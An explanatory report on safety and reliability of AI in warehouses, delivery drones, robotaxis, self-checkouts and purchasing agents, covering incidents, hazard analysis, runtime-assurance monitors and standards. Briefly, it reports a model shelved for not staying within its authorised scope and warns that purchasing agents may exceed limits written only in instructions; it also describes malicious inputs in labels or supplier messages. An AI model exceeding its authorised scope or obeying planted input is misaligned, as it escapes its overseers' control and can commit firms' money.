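# The safety and reliability of AI in warehouses, delivery, shop checkouts and supply-chain purchasing

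## What changes when AI acts on goods, vehicles and payments

Physical commerce is the making, storing, moving and selling of goods. It has used machines for generations, from conveyor belts to barcode tills, and for most of that time they followed instructions written by engineers. Models trained on data now choose some of the actions, such as which route a robot takes across a warehouse floor, how an arm grips a parcel, when a vehicle brakes, whether to flag a shopper at a self-checkout for not scanning an item, and how many cases of a product a shop buys next week. Mistakes can injure people, stop a warehouse, lead staff to accuse an honest customer, or commit a firm to stock it cannot sell.

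Amazon operates more robots than any other organisation, according to Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026). The company announced that it had deployed its millionth robot, in a network of more than 300 facilities. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) dates the announcement to 30 June 2025. The figure is Amazon's own, and because it counts robots "deployed", it may include machines that have since been retired. It also covers very different equipment. Many of the robots are wheeled units that carry shelves around areas closed to staff, while a newer model called Proteus works in the same areas as employees.

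In *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, the International Federation of Robotics (2026) reports sales of 117,500 transport and logistics robots in 2025, up 21 per cent from the previous year. The federation, an industry body, used a sample of 238 suppliers and did not extrapolate to the whole industry, so the true total is probably higher. It also counted sales of about 7,000 full-size humanoid robots in 2025, and said that most current uses are specialised and often need a person to steer the robot remotely.

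Alphabet's driverless-taxi company Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November 2026 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo carries passengers rather than parcels, but its recalls are useful here because they put on public record the kind of fault that a warehouse operator can often keep private.

### One order, from purchase to doorstep

All these systems run the same loop. Sensors or records provide data on the current situation, software selects an action, and a motor or a payment system carries it out. The action changes the situation, so the loop starts again with new data. A robot arm may repeat the loop many times a second, while a system that orders stock may repeat it once a day.

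Weeks before a household orders a bottle of shampoo online, a retailer has to buy the stock. An AI agent, a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, can read the sales records, estimate demand and send the supplier a purchase order. Some agents also negotiate the price. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff in June 2025 that the company was using AI to forecast demand and decide where to keep inventory (Shibu, 2025, *Amazon Now Employs Nearly as Many Robots as People in Its Warehouses*). Letting software commit the money goes further than forecasting, because a person can still ignore a forecast.

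The shampoo then arrives by lorry. A robot at the loading bay photographs the wall of cartons, selects a carton, and pulls it onto a conveyor. If the stack slumps, the next photograph shows the cartons in a different arrangement, and the robot has to choose again. The learned function that turns what a robot senses into its next movements is called a policy. Some recent policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements.

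Inside the warehouse, the bottle passes between several machines. Infobae reported that in Amazon's buildings, Hercules robots carry whole shelving units, an arm called Sparrow recognises individual products, and an arm called Robin uses eight suction cups to lift single packages out of jumbled piles. Amazon says Robin sets each package on a wheeled unit bound for the loading dock. A set of AI models named DeepFleet directs the robot traffic, and Amazon says it has improved the fleet's travel time by 10 per cent.

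A van, a pavement robot or a drone makes the delivery. On 20 November 2026, a family in Huntington Woods, near Detroit, ordered shampoo from Amazon and learned that it would come by drone in seven minutes. The drone left the bottle in the back garden. As it climbed away, it hit a fibre-optic cable, lost a propeller and came down on the neighbour's garage, according to a CNN report published by WSVN as *Amazon drone crashes into garage after delivering shampoo in Detroit-area neighborhood*.

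Other bottles from the same shipment go to a shop. At the point of sale (the place and equipment where a customer's purchase is recorded and paid for), a till scans the barcode or a camera system infers what the shopper took. The sale updates the stock record, which is used to prepare the next purchase order. If the camera misses a bottle, the record stays one too high, and the next order to the supplier may be one bottle too small even if the ordering agent works correctly.

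### Four differences from a chatbot

People ordinarily read a chatbot's text before anything happens as a result, which provides a safety check that nobody had to design. That check is missing when an AI system's output goes straight to a motor or a bank.

When AI acts on goods, vehicles and payments, some of its actions cannot be undone. Amazon's current delivery drone, the MK30, drops packages from about 13 feet up, according to Jack Daleo's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* in FLYING. Attack of the Fanboy's *Why did an Amazon drone crash in Huntington Woods, Michigan?* (2026) relayed reports of drops that broke the contents, and of one parcel that landed in a Texas customer's swimming pool. No command to the drone can help after the release, so any check has to come before it. Payments are easier to reverse, since a shop can refund a wrong charge and a buyer can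 often cancel a purchase order until the supplier ships. A public accusation of theft is harder to reverse, even if an apology comes within minutes.

People also have very little time to step in. In January 2026 a child ran from behind a double-parked car into the path of a Waymo taxi in Santa Monica. Waymo says the taxi braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before it struck the child (Motor1, *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch*, 2026). At 17 mph a car travels about seven and a half metres per second, so it would have covered much of the remaining distance in the time a remote supervisor took to notice the child.

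A second failure can also follow soon after the first. In October 2025 a crane operator in Tolleson, Arizona, felt an impact and found that an MK30 had hit the crane. While the operator was investigating, a second MK30 hit the same crane, FLYING reported, citing preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. Amazon then paused the Arizona service. Warehouse robots present a related difficulty. James Kuffner, chief technology officer of the warehouse-robot vendor Symbotic, acknowledges in *Physical AI in the supply chain* that such a system can easily become too complex for any one person to grasp its state in real time. Someone who does not understand what the machines are doing cannot usefully interrupt them, even if the alarm sounds quickly.

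The third difference is incomplete sensing, as the Huntington Woods crash shows. Amazon has described the MK30 as able to steer around obstacles that satellite images may have missed, such as clotheslines. Yet the drone rose into a cable while a resident watched and could see what was about to happen. Michael Healander runs Airspace Link, a company that helps coordinate drone traffic, including Amazon's. He said in WXYZ's *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable* that some low-altitude places "aren't mapped well enough", and suggested more detection on the aircraft. Almost exactly a year earlier, on 18 November 2025, another MK30 had clipped an internet cable while leaving a customer's garden in Waco, Texas.

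Sensors can also lose sight of something they have already detected. In May 2026 a Waymo taxi stopped at a junction on a police officer's signal, but something then blocked its view of the officer before a collision. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* compares this with a human driver, who keeps obeying the officer even when a lorry passes between them. The software has to keep following the instruction while the officer is out of view, and a better camera would not make it do so.

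Finally, a single faulty model can run in thousands of places at once. In April 2026 an empty Waymo taxi in San Antonio drove into a flooded road. The resulting recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and regulators estimated that 100 per cent of them had the defect, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). A bad batch of bolts affects only the cars that received them, but a fault in shared software is present in every vehicle that runs it and could cause the same failure in similar weather.

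Shared software speeds up repairs as well. Waymo sent an interim update to its whole fleet by the day of the flood incident, faster than mechanics could have replaced a faulty part in every car. But an inadequate repair spreads just as fast. In November 2026 US road-safety regulators opened an inquiry into whether a Waymo update from late 2025 had failed to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after the company said it had deployed the fix, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

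### Safety and reliability

Safety means that no one comes to harm, while reliability means that the job gets done. People often use the words interchangeably, and suppliers have some reason to encourage this, because it is easier to count completed jobs than to collect evidence about injuries that have not happened yet.

The shampoo flight shows that a system can complete its task without being safe. The bottle arrived intact, but the drone, which weighed just under 80 pounds, then fell into a residential street and "became entangled in power lines", according to the aviation regulator's preliminary report as quoted in Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*. The crash hurt nobody, though a passer-by was close enough to film it. A record of completed deliveries would list the flight as a success. More often, a system fails without harming anyone.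 When Fortune (2024) toured an Amazon warehouse near Nashville, the visit began late because a robotic system had broken down, and work stopped while staff repaired it, with no reported harm to anyone.

The two aims can also conflict. A warehouse robot might be set to halt whenever anything moves within five metres. It would work well in an empty aisle, but in a busy one it would halt every minute or so, and each time an employee would have to walk over, check the area and restart it. The robot would probably never run into anybody, but it would move very few boxes. Its stops may also create a risk, since the employee would keep walking into an area where other machines are moving. A manager with late orders would want to cut the distance to two metres.

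During power cuts in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's taxis halted in traffic and caused gridlock, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026). Stopping is the usual safe state, the condition a system enters when it cannot continue safely. Whether stopping is safe depends on where the machine is. A pallet robot can stand still on a warehouse floor for an hour, but a car stopped in a junction blocks other traffic. A drone cannot stop in mid-air for long, so the MK30's emergency routine has it scan the ground for a clear place to land.

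The flooded road in San Antonio shows the opposite error. The software recognised the water and slowed the car, but then let it drive on when it was dangerous to continue. Correcting in the other direction also has a drawback. After Waymo's taxis later repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes, California barred them from the state's freeways, and the company withdrew from freeways across the country while it worked on a remedy. The ban removes the hazard but also prevents every trip that needs a freeway. Anyone who judges such a system should look at both the harm and the work completed, because an operator can improve either one by sacrificing the other.

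### Written rules and learned behaviour

Conventional automation follows rules that a person wrote, such as "if the light beam across the doorway breaks, cut power to the arm". An engineer can read this rule, test it with the beam broken and unbroken, and explain afterwards why the arm stopped. But such rules cover only the cases their authors foresaw. Kuffner, who sells machines that perceive a messy building and adapt, contrasts them with conveyor-style automation, which he calls fast and precise but "rigid, hard-coded and fragile". That description is fair, since a carton that arrives sideways can jam a line built for cartons that arrive straight.

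Training a learned system adjusts a very large number of internal values until its outputs fit the example data. Developers can't look up in those values what a robot will do with a torn carton, so they have to test it on torn cartons and count how often it fails. If an arm picks up 990 of 1,000 test parcels, they can estimate that it will fail on roughly one in a hundred similar parcels in similar light. That result is much weaker evidence of how the arm will handle shiny Christmas wrapping if the trials took place in June.

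A good average safety record can hide problems in particular conditions. Waymo claims 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and TecnoAndroid reports that claim alongside eleven episodes involving closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November 2026. Both can be true, because the average covers every kind of road the fleet drives and freeway roadworks are a small part of it. A buyer whose site is more like the roadworks than the average street learns little from the 95 per cent figure.

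Counts of robots do not show how many have learned behaviour. The international standard defines an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator" with three or more axes, which covers both an arm that repeats one fixed path and an arm controlled by a trained model. By that definition, factories had 5 million robots in operation in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *117,000 Transport and logistics' robots lead as top application* (2026). According to All About Industries, the federation describes generative AI as a step away from purely rule-based logic and expects robots to learn tasks partly from simulation. This expectation does not show how many robots now in use have learned behaviour.

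Hand-written software also fails. An MK30 drone crashed during testing in Oregon in December 2024, and the NTSB gave the probable cause as a wrong altitude indication from a recent software update, which led to a loss of engine power (reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*). That kind of fault can occur without machine learning. But people can check a short written rule completely, so careful designs put a few such rules around a learned model as external limits, such as a top speed, a closed area or a spending cap. A working cap of £5,000 per purchase order blocks a £50,000 order, however strange the forecast behind it.

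## Deciding what the model may control

Before testing a model, a firm has to decide which actions the model may take without a person's approval. This decision depends more on the action than on the model. If software only picks the next shelf for a robot to visit, frequent errors waste only time, but if it also sets how close the robot passes to people, errors at the same rate could break someone's arm. Safety engineers start with a hazard analysis, which lists the ways an action could cause harm and rates each one.

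### From a list of harms to a decision

The list should cover predictable misuse as well as normal use. Sooner or later an employee will reach past a moving arm to free a stuck box, even if the training forbids it. It should also cover hazards from the goods themselves. In 2018 a robot at a New Jersey fulfilment centre punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital, according to EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*. The robot was working normally, so a list confined to collisions would have missed this hazard. A US standard, ANSI R15.08 Part 2, now requires firms that deploy warehouse robots to assess the risks at their own site before installation. Earlier standards put most such duties on manufacturers.

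The team then rates each harm by severity, likelihood and reversibility. Likelihood is the hardest to rate because a new system has no record on that site. A cautious team will assume a failure is likely until tests show otherwise. How often the action happens also matters. A building that makes 10,000 lifts a day should expect about one error every day, even if only one lift in 10,000 goes wrong.

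With the ratings in hand, the team can choose how much authority to give the model:

- The model may act alone if the worst plausible harm is small and easy to undo.
- It may act within external limits if the harm is serious but a simple rule can prevent it.
- It may only advise if no simple rule can separate a good action from a bad one, and a person has the time and information to check.

The model should not control a task if a mistake would be serious and neither a rule nor a person could catch it in time.

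Removing a hazard is often better than controlling it. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, puts safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. The same order appears in ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI in safety systems, which India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). In the New Jersey case, safe design could have meant keeping aerosol cans out of the robots' area.

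The table applies the method to three actions. The ratings are illustrative, and another site could reasonably reach different ones.

| Action | Worst plausible harm | Severity | Likelihood | Reversible? | Model's authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a tote near a worker | The arm or a falling tote breaks a bone | High | Many lifts a day, often with someone in reach | No | Act within external limits |
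| Flagging a shopper | Staff accuse an honest customer in public | Medium | High across thousands of visits | Only partly | Advise staff |
| Placing a $50,000 order | The firm pays for stock it cannot sell | Depends on the firm's size | Unknown for a new agent | Often, until the supplier ships | Prepare the order for approval |

When a robot arm is handling a tote (a plastic bin for warehouse goods), no supervisor could approve each movement in time, so the model must control the lift directly rather than just give advice. But simple rules can address most of the danger. The model can choose where to grip and which path to take, while separate equipment limits the arm's speed and force and stops it when a person comes too close.

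There is no comparable rule for shoppers, because a thief and a tired parent can make the same movement over a scanner. Suppose a shop has 2,000 self-checkout visits a day and the model wrongly flags one honest customer in a hundred. Staff would get about 20 false alarms a day, perhaps alongside four correct ones. The model could safely display a neutral request to scan the item again without staff approval, but a member of staff should decide whether to approach anyone.

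A model's advice can turn into a decision if people stop questioning it. *Using AI to Improve Safety* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, warns about this with tools that rank jobs by risk of injury. It recommends treating a risk score as one data point and leaving supervisors with the final authority to stop work. Similarly, if checkout staff approach every customer a model flags, its flags in effect determine whom they approach.

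The order is easier, because waiting an hour for a manager's approval usually does little harm. A large chain might let an agent place a $50,000 order without approval, but for a single shop that could be several months' wages. Whatever the limit, the payment system should enforce it, along with a cap on total spending so that several small orders cannot add up to a large one. Writing the limit into the agent's instructions is not enough, because the agent may not stay within it. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Delo's *Podjetja UI niso niti približno dovolj previdna* also reports a cancelled release after researchers raised safety concerns.

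### A capable controller with a simple one behind it

When a model controlling a moving machine reaches a set limit, something dependable needs to take over. Engineers commonly use a design called Simplex, which belongs to a family of methods known as runtime assurance. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, performs the task and does not have to be proven safe. A much simpler safe controller handles situations that could become dangerous, for example by braking. A safety monitor selects which of the two controls the machine.

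The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still prevent the harm. For example, a driverless pallet truck might be heading for a storage rack at 2 metres per second. Its brakes take half a second to respond and then cut its speed by 1 metre per second every second. The truck travels 1 metre before the brakes act and 2 metres while braking, so the monitor must switch when the rack is at least 3 metres away. At half the speed, 1 metre is enough. Any real design would add a margin for wet floors and heavy loads.

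For more complicated machines, engineers work out all the positions and speeds from which the safe controller can recover, called its region of attraction. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, applied this to mobile robots that follow a path. Their system has several safe controllers and calculates the safe region for the current situation as the robot runs. It kept the robot safe when they deliberately introduced faults, and also when a controller trained to imitate examples was driving it.

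The drawback is that engineers can rely only on the part of the region they have certified. If that part is small, the monitor takes over in many situations the model would have handled, and the robot gets less done. Jäger and colleagues use several safe controllers to try to leave the model in control in more of these situations.

Much of the appeal for a buyer is that the safety argument rests on the monitor and the safe controller, so in principle the supplier can retrain or replace the model without repeating that argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), still a draft, calls this separation and contends that a widely used way of certifying these systems fails to preserve it. The monitor's settings could be one cause. In the version of Simplex described by *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), testing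 supplies the failures to watch for and the thresholds for switching. If those tests used the old model, the new one may fail in ways the thresholds do not cover. Before accepting an update, a buyer should therefore ask which of the monitor's settings depend on the old model's behaviour.

A Simplex system needs a verified backup controller as well as a checking step. *PIER* (2026) describes software for cable-handling robots that checks the evidence for a proposed action before allowing it. The paper states that the software includes no verified backup controller and that its checks should not be equated with runtime-assurance guarantees. Sales diagrams may show a box labelled "safety check" without disclosing such limits.

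The backup also needs a safe state to put the system in. An arm that loses permission to move while holding a tote could freeze, lower the tote or let go, and letting go might be the worst choice. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, advises industrial teams to define approved exit states for such moments in advance. For a purchase order, the exit state can simply be to leave the order unsent, although a shop that sells fresh milk cannot do so for long.

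### Why a neural network is hard to certify

ISO 13849, the standard for safety-related machine controls, grades how dependable the backup has to be. It gives each safety function, meaning a part of the machine intended to prevent injury, a performance level from a (lowest) to e (highest).

The required level comes from a risk graph, which a personal reference page titled *ISO 13849-1:2023* sets out. The assessor decides whether the injury could be irreversible, whether people are exposed frequently, and whether they could avoid the harm once it begins. An arm that works beside someone all day exposes them frequently and could cause a permanent injury, so the graph gives level d if the worker could usually step clear and level e if not.

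Each of the five performance levels corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. *Determining the Performance Level to EN ISO 13849-1* (boxic24, 2026) gives the overall range as 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸. That is from one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours, a little over a year of continuous running, to one in 100 million hours, or more than 11,000 years.

Nobody can run a test for that long, so engineers calculate the level from evidence about the design. *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen* (Hauke, Bömer and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, lists this evidence: the arrangement of the circuits, the reliability of the components, the share of faults that self-tests detect, the quality of the software, and protection against a single cause disabling several parts at once. For a switch or a relay, much of this evidence comes from counting how many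 operations similar parts complete before they fail.

A large neural network does not fit this method well. DGUV's *Fourth Edition of EN ISO 13849-1* explains that the current edition of the standard requires a precise definition of each safety function, including its triggering event and the required reaction. An interrupted light beam is a precise trigger, but a person in a camera image is not, because the definition leaves open which patterns of pixels count as a person. The network has to learn those patterns from examples, which cannot include every crouching worker, reflective jacket or half-hidden arm.

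A neural network's errors also differ in kind from a relay's. When a relay wears out, a second relay will probably not fail at the same moment. A network that misses a worker kneeling behind a pallet may miss the next one too, even if no component is faulty. Running two copies of the network would catch a broken chip but would not remove the blind spot, since both copies share it.

Suppose a network detects 999 of every 1,000 people who approach a robot, and ten people approach each hour. It will miss someone about once in 100 hours, a hundred times more often than the loosest performance level permits. The comparison is imperfect, because the permitted rates were designed for faults in controls and a missed person is not always in danger, but it shows why 99.9 per cent accuracy does not satisfy a safety engineer. Retraining adds another difficulty because, as the Bureau of Indian Standards'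 text points out, a model that keeps improving moves away from the behaviour its developers tested.

Some researchers are trying to bring AI perception within the standard anyway. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that turns written safety regulations into checks a computer can run, and runs them on two parallel channels. The paper presents it as a path towards level d using inexpensive hardware, not as a certified system.

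In humanoids (robots with a roughly human form, usually balancing on two legs), a learned policy can be part of the backup itself. For *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens (2026) put a Unitree G1 humanoid in a small work cell with a light curtain across the open side. If anyone interrupts the curtain, a safety controller sends the robot a stop command. An ordinary robot arm would then have its power cut, but a walking humanoid would fall over, so it has to use its balancing software to come to a standing halt. Ding and colleagues could apply established methods to everything up to the stop command, but they had no failure rate for the robot's response, so they could not give a performance level for the stop as a whole.

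### The dispute over AI in safety functions

Michael Bearman argues in EHS Today's July 2026 article that AI should never be responsible for warehouse safety. He accepts AI for navigation and routing. But he wants a separate system with fixed, checkable logic to decide whether a robot stops before it reaches a worker, because that system has to work even when the navigation model has misread the scene. Bearman is Chief Administrative and Safety Officer of Vecna Robotics, which supplies warehouse robots, according to MarketScale's *Robot Safety Is a Survival Skill, Not a Perk*. If Vecna's robots follow his advice, the company would benefit from buyers ruling out competitors that use AI for safety.

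Amit Goel, who leads the robotics ecosystem at the chip designer NVIDIA, takes a different view. He told a reporter in June 2026, in an article carried by Mint, that a robot's "safety brain" and its "functional brain" should communicate frequently and share far more detail about the situation. NVIDIA also has a product to sell here, Halos for Robotics, a package of computing hardware and safety software that it launched on 22 June 2026 (NVIDIA (2026)). One of its partners, FORT Robotics (2026), promotes the same approach as a way to reduce "costly robot slowdowns".

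NVIDIA's technical account gives an example of what Goel means. An autonomous forklift has to load a lorry trailer, but its onboard sensors mistake the trailer walls and cargo for obstacles, so it crawls or stops. In NVIDIA's design, cameras around the loading area feed an AI model that tracks people and vehicles. If the forklift is inside the trailer and the area is clear, the system mutes the forklift's safety sensors. When a worker steps into the area, it switches them back on. Another program checks for blocked cameras, bad lighting and other unfamiliar images, and also switches the sensors back on if it finds any.

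Goel has a point that a separate layer cannot detect every hazard. A proximity sensor measures distance, and may not distinguish a trailer wall from a person or find someone around a corner. It also has no information about whether the robot's task makes sense. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a similar gap in vehicles, where safety filters mostly check for collisions and whether the next manoeuvre is possible. They do not test whether a higher-level command would still let the vehicle finish its route or keep it out of restricted areas. A layer that monitored only speed and distance would have missed even Bearman's own example, the can of bear repellent. He assigns that kind of hazard to the site risk assessment.

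The two designs are more similar than their slogans suggest. *Nvidia First to Roll Out Full-Stack Safety System for Physical AI* (James, 2026) also reports that NVIDIA's final decision runs on fixed logic in an isolated part of the chip with its own power and clock. Bearman would presumably approve of that. The important disagreement is about the information this logic receives, since it will mute the sensors if the AI wrongly classifies the loading area as empty. The program that detects unfamiliar images helps with fog or a failed lamp, but it may not catch a mistake the AI makes with high confidence about an ordinary-looking picture.

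A model that can only slow a robot down or add an extra stop leaves the conventional protection in place when it is wrong, but one that can switch protection off needs evidence as strong as the evidence for the protection it removes. NVIDIA says that the inspection company TÜV Rheinland has inspected the trailer system as a "safety concept". This offers some reassurance, but it does not certify an installed system.

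Current standards work allows for AI in safety functions but does not yet provide a settled way to approve it. TR 5469 notes that mature safety standards do not cover AI, and some forbid it. It classifies AI by how a system uses it and how well existing methods can check it. At usage level D, the AI has no effect on the safety function because designers have separated the two, and existing standards apply even if nobody can verify the AI. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes such a case, in which a model helps operators understand how a gas leak is spreading while an independent conventional system performs the emergency shutdown.

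At the other end, usage level A1, the AI can make decisions inside the safety function. The report allows this if existing methods, alone or with additional ones, can show that the risk is low enough. According to the report, no adequate approach is known for AI that neither option can check, and it suggests that deep learning models will often fall into this group or the group that needs additional methods. NVIDIA's trailer system seems to belong near A1, because the AI's output can disable a protection. Bearman's "never" is stricter than the report, though the practical result may be much the same for a large network today.

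A fuller set of documents, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is being drafted. It covers both AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions placed around AI, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3* records that the part with worked examples was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. NVIDIA says it is the convenor of this work. Companies with relevant engineers often help to write standards, but buyers should know that one side of the dispute is helping to draft the rules.

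Bearman suggests asking vendors what performance level the safety system has and what happens when the AI is wrong or unavailable. Given the trailer example, buyers should also ask whether anything the AI reports can switch off, shorten or delay a protection. If it can, they should ask for evidence of how often the AI misses people under the site's own lighting and layout.

### When someone manipulates the input

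The hazards described so far are accidental, but people outside the firm can also cause them on purpose. A vehicle reads road signs, a sorting robot reads parcel labels, and a purchasing agent reads messages from suppliers. Someone can put false or misleading information in any of these to change what the system does. TR 5469 lists malicious inputs as a risk factor, and the planned TS 22440 documents will cover how security threats affect safety.

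Likelihood is especially hard to rate when interference is deliberate. Misprinted labels occur at random, so past records give some idea of how often to expect them. But someone who wants free goods or a fraudulent payment can repeat whatever works and choose the busiest hour of the year to do it. For these hazards, the team should consider how much a person could gain and how easily they could access the input, and give less weight to the absence of past incidents.

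External limits help because many do not depend on the manipulated information. A light curtain stops a robot arm regardless of the parcel label, and a payment system can refuse an order above the cap however persuasive the supplier's email was. External limits help much less when they rely on the same input as the model. If one camera both guides a forklift and confirms the aisle is empty, a single misleading image could defeat both functions. The hazard list should therefore record where each limit gets its information and who outside the firm could alter it.

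## Choosing warehouse tasks that a learned robot can do

A robot with good external limits may be safe but still drop too many parcels to be useful. General-purpose robot models published in 2026 can often put an unfamiliar object into a container, but many fail after a change as simple as moving the object. Some warehouse tasks vary much more than others from one attempt to the next, so the choice of task matters at least as much as the choice of robot.

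### From camera images to movement

A vision-language-action model receives camera images, the current positions of the robot's joints, and an instruction such as "put the blue box in the tote". It outputs a short sequence of movement commands, called an action chunk. The robot carries out some of the chunk while its cameras take new images, the model produces another chunk, and the cycle repeats until the task ends.

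*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of this kind from the company Physical Intelligence. The model's larger part, which began as a general model of images and text, interprets the scene. A smaller part, the "action expert", starts with random numbers and refines them in five rounds into a chunk of 50 commands. Most of the company's robots execute 50 commands a second, so one chunk covers a second of movement. The robot uses only the first 15 or 25 commands before it moves on to a newer chunk, so it revises its plan every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds.

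A robot takes longer to act if it first reasons about the scene. In *MolmoAct2*, Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026) timed two versions of an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The standard version took about 0.18 seconds to produce ten commands on a high-end processor. A version that first estimates how far away each part of the scene is took about 0.79 seconds. A parcel on a conveyor running at half a metre per second would move about 9 centimetres while the standard version computed its commands, and about 40 centimetres with the slower version. The slower version did slightly better on a set of simulated tasks, scoring 98.1 per cent against 97.2.

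π0.7 gets around some of the delay by running slow and fast processes side by side. One model breaks the job into steps, and another generates a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later. The picture changes when the step changes, or after four seconds, and the action expert keeps moving the arm in the meantime. If a worker shifts the tote just after a new picture appears, the robot has an outdated goal for up to four seconds, although its cameras still show where the tote really is.

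### Learning from demonstrations and from practice

Most training begins with people steering a robot by remote control. A computer records the camera images and the operator's movements, and the policy learns to predict the movements from the images, which is called imitation learning. Fang and colleagues collected 34,500 such demonstrations on a two-armed robot, totaling more than 720 hours, for tasks including folding clothes, packing medication and scanning groceries. The average demonstration lasted about 75 seconds.

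A policy that only imitates human operators also learns their hesitations and mistakes. Reinforcement learning can improve on their performance. The robot attempts the task and receives a score for the result, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Physical Intelligence had used this method to produce specialist models for making espresso, folding laundry and building cardboard boxes. π0.7 learned from recordings of those specialists, along with ordinary demonstrations, failed attempts and human corrections. Ai and colleagues report that it roughly matched the specialists and that it folded more laundry and built more boxes per hour, though the company was testing its own product.

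Failed attempts helped train π0.7 only because labels identified them. Each recording in the training data could carry a speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and a note of any mistakes, and at run time the robot's prompt always specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. In laundry-folding tests of versions trained without these labels, adding lower-quality recordings could make the robot worse. A warehouse that plans to improve its robots with its own data should therefore budget for people to label it.

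### Why small errors grow

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) attributes the unreliability of learned robots to variability, distribution shift and compounding errors. Distribution shift means that conditions on site differ from those in the training data, for example because a supplier has changed its packaging or someone has replaced a lamp.

Fang and colleagues trained their model on four two-armed tasks, such as stacking cups and storing test tubes, then tested it while changing one thing at a time. The model scored 62 per cent under different lighting, 60 per cent when they reworded the instruction and 54 per cent with unfamiliar objects nearby. It scored 26 per cent when they moved the target objects to places outside the training data. They ran only 20 trials for each kind of change, so the figures could easily be off by several points. The last result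 is still a concern for loading docks, because cartons rarely arrive in exactly the same place twice.

A policy's own mistakes can also lead it into unfamiliar conditions. Suppose an arm grips a bottle a centimetre too high, and the next image shows the bottle tilting. The human operators gripped bottles properly, so their demonstrations included almost no images like this. The policy's next movement is therefore more likely to be wrong, which can tilt the bottle further.

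Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this effect in 2010. Take a task with T steps, and let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step while the robot is in situations that the demonstrations cover. In the worst case, the first mistake puts the robot somewhere so unfamiliar that every remaining step is wrong as well. A mistake at the first step then costs T wrong steps, a mistake at the second costs T − 1, and so on. The expected number of wrong steps is at most

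ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2,

which grows roughly with the square of the task's length. With one mistake per 1,000 steps, a task of 100 steps has up to about 5 wrong steps on average, and a task of 200 steps has up to about 20. Doubling the length has quadrupled the error.

This is an upper limit, and a robot that can recover will do much better. If each mistake leads to at most five wrong steps before the robot is back on track, the 200-step task has about one wrong step on average, and that number grows only in proportion to the task's length. In 2011, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed a method called DAgger for teaching recovery. The policy controls the robot, an expert marks what it should have done in the situations it got into, and those answers are added to the training data for the next round, so the robot also learns from situations like the tilted bottle.

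Current developers use looser versions of the same idea. π0.7's training data includes human corrections made while a policy was running, and Ai and colleagues say imperfect recordings make the model more robust because they cover more situations. When they left out all recordings of robots working autonomously, performance fell on every task they compared. But those recordings also included the specialists' best work, so the test does not show how much of the benefit came from learning to recover. Agia's method traces a robot's successes and failures back to the demonstrations that most influenced them, so that developers can remove the harmful ones.

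Action chunks help by reducing the number of decisions the model makes. A ten-second task at 50 commands a second needs 500 decisions if the model chooses each command separately, but only 20 if the robot executes 25 commands at a time. This leaves fewer chances for one error to lead to another. But half a second of movement is harder to predict than a single command, so each decision may be less accurate. And if a parcel slips just after a chunk begins, the robot may continue for up to half a second as though it were still holding the parcel.

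### Success rates on real robots

The results below all come from physical robots. π0.5 is an earlier Physical Intelligence model that other research teams often use for comparison. Its results here come from *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026), which tested it against a new system called Pigey.

| Model | Tasks | Trials | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
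| MolmoAct2 on a research arm | Five pick-and-place tasks with unfamiliar objects, no extra training | 15 per task | 87.1% |
| MolmoAct2 on a low-cost arm | Five pick-and-place tasks with unfamiliar objects, no extra training | 15 per task | 56.7% |
| MolmoAct2 on two-armed robots | Eight tasks such as stacking cups and hanging tools, after training on each | 50 per task | 50.1% |
| π0.5 | Four plain pick-and-place tasks | 5 per task | 95% |
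| π0.5 | Eight tasks that need general knowledge or comparison | 5 per task | 0% |
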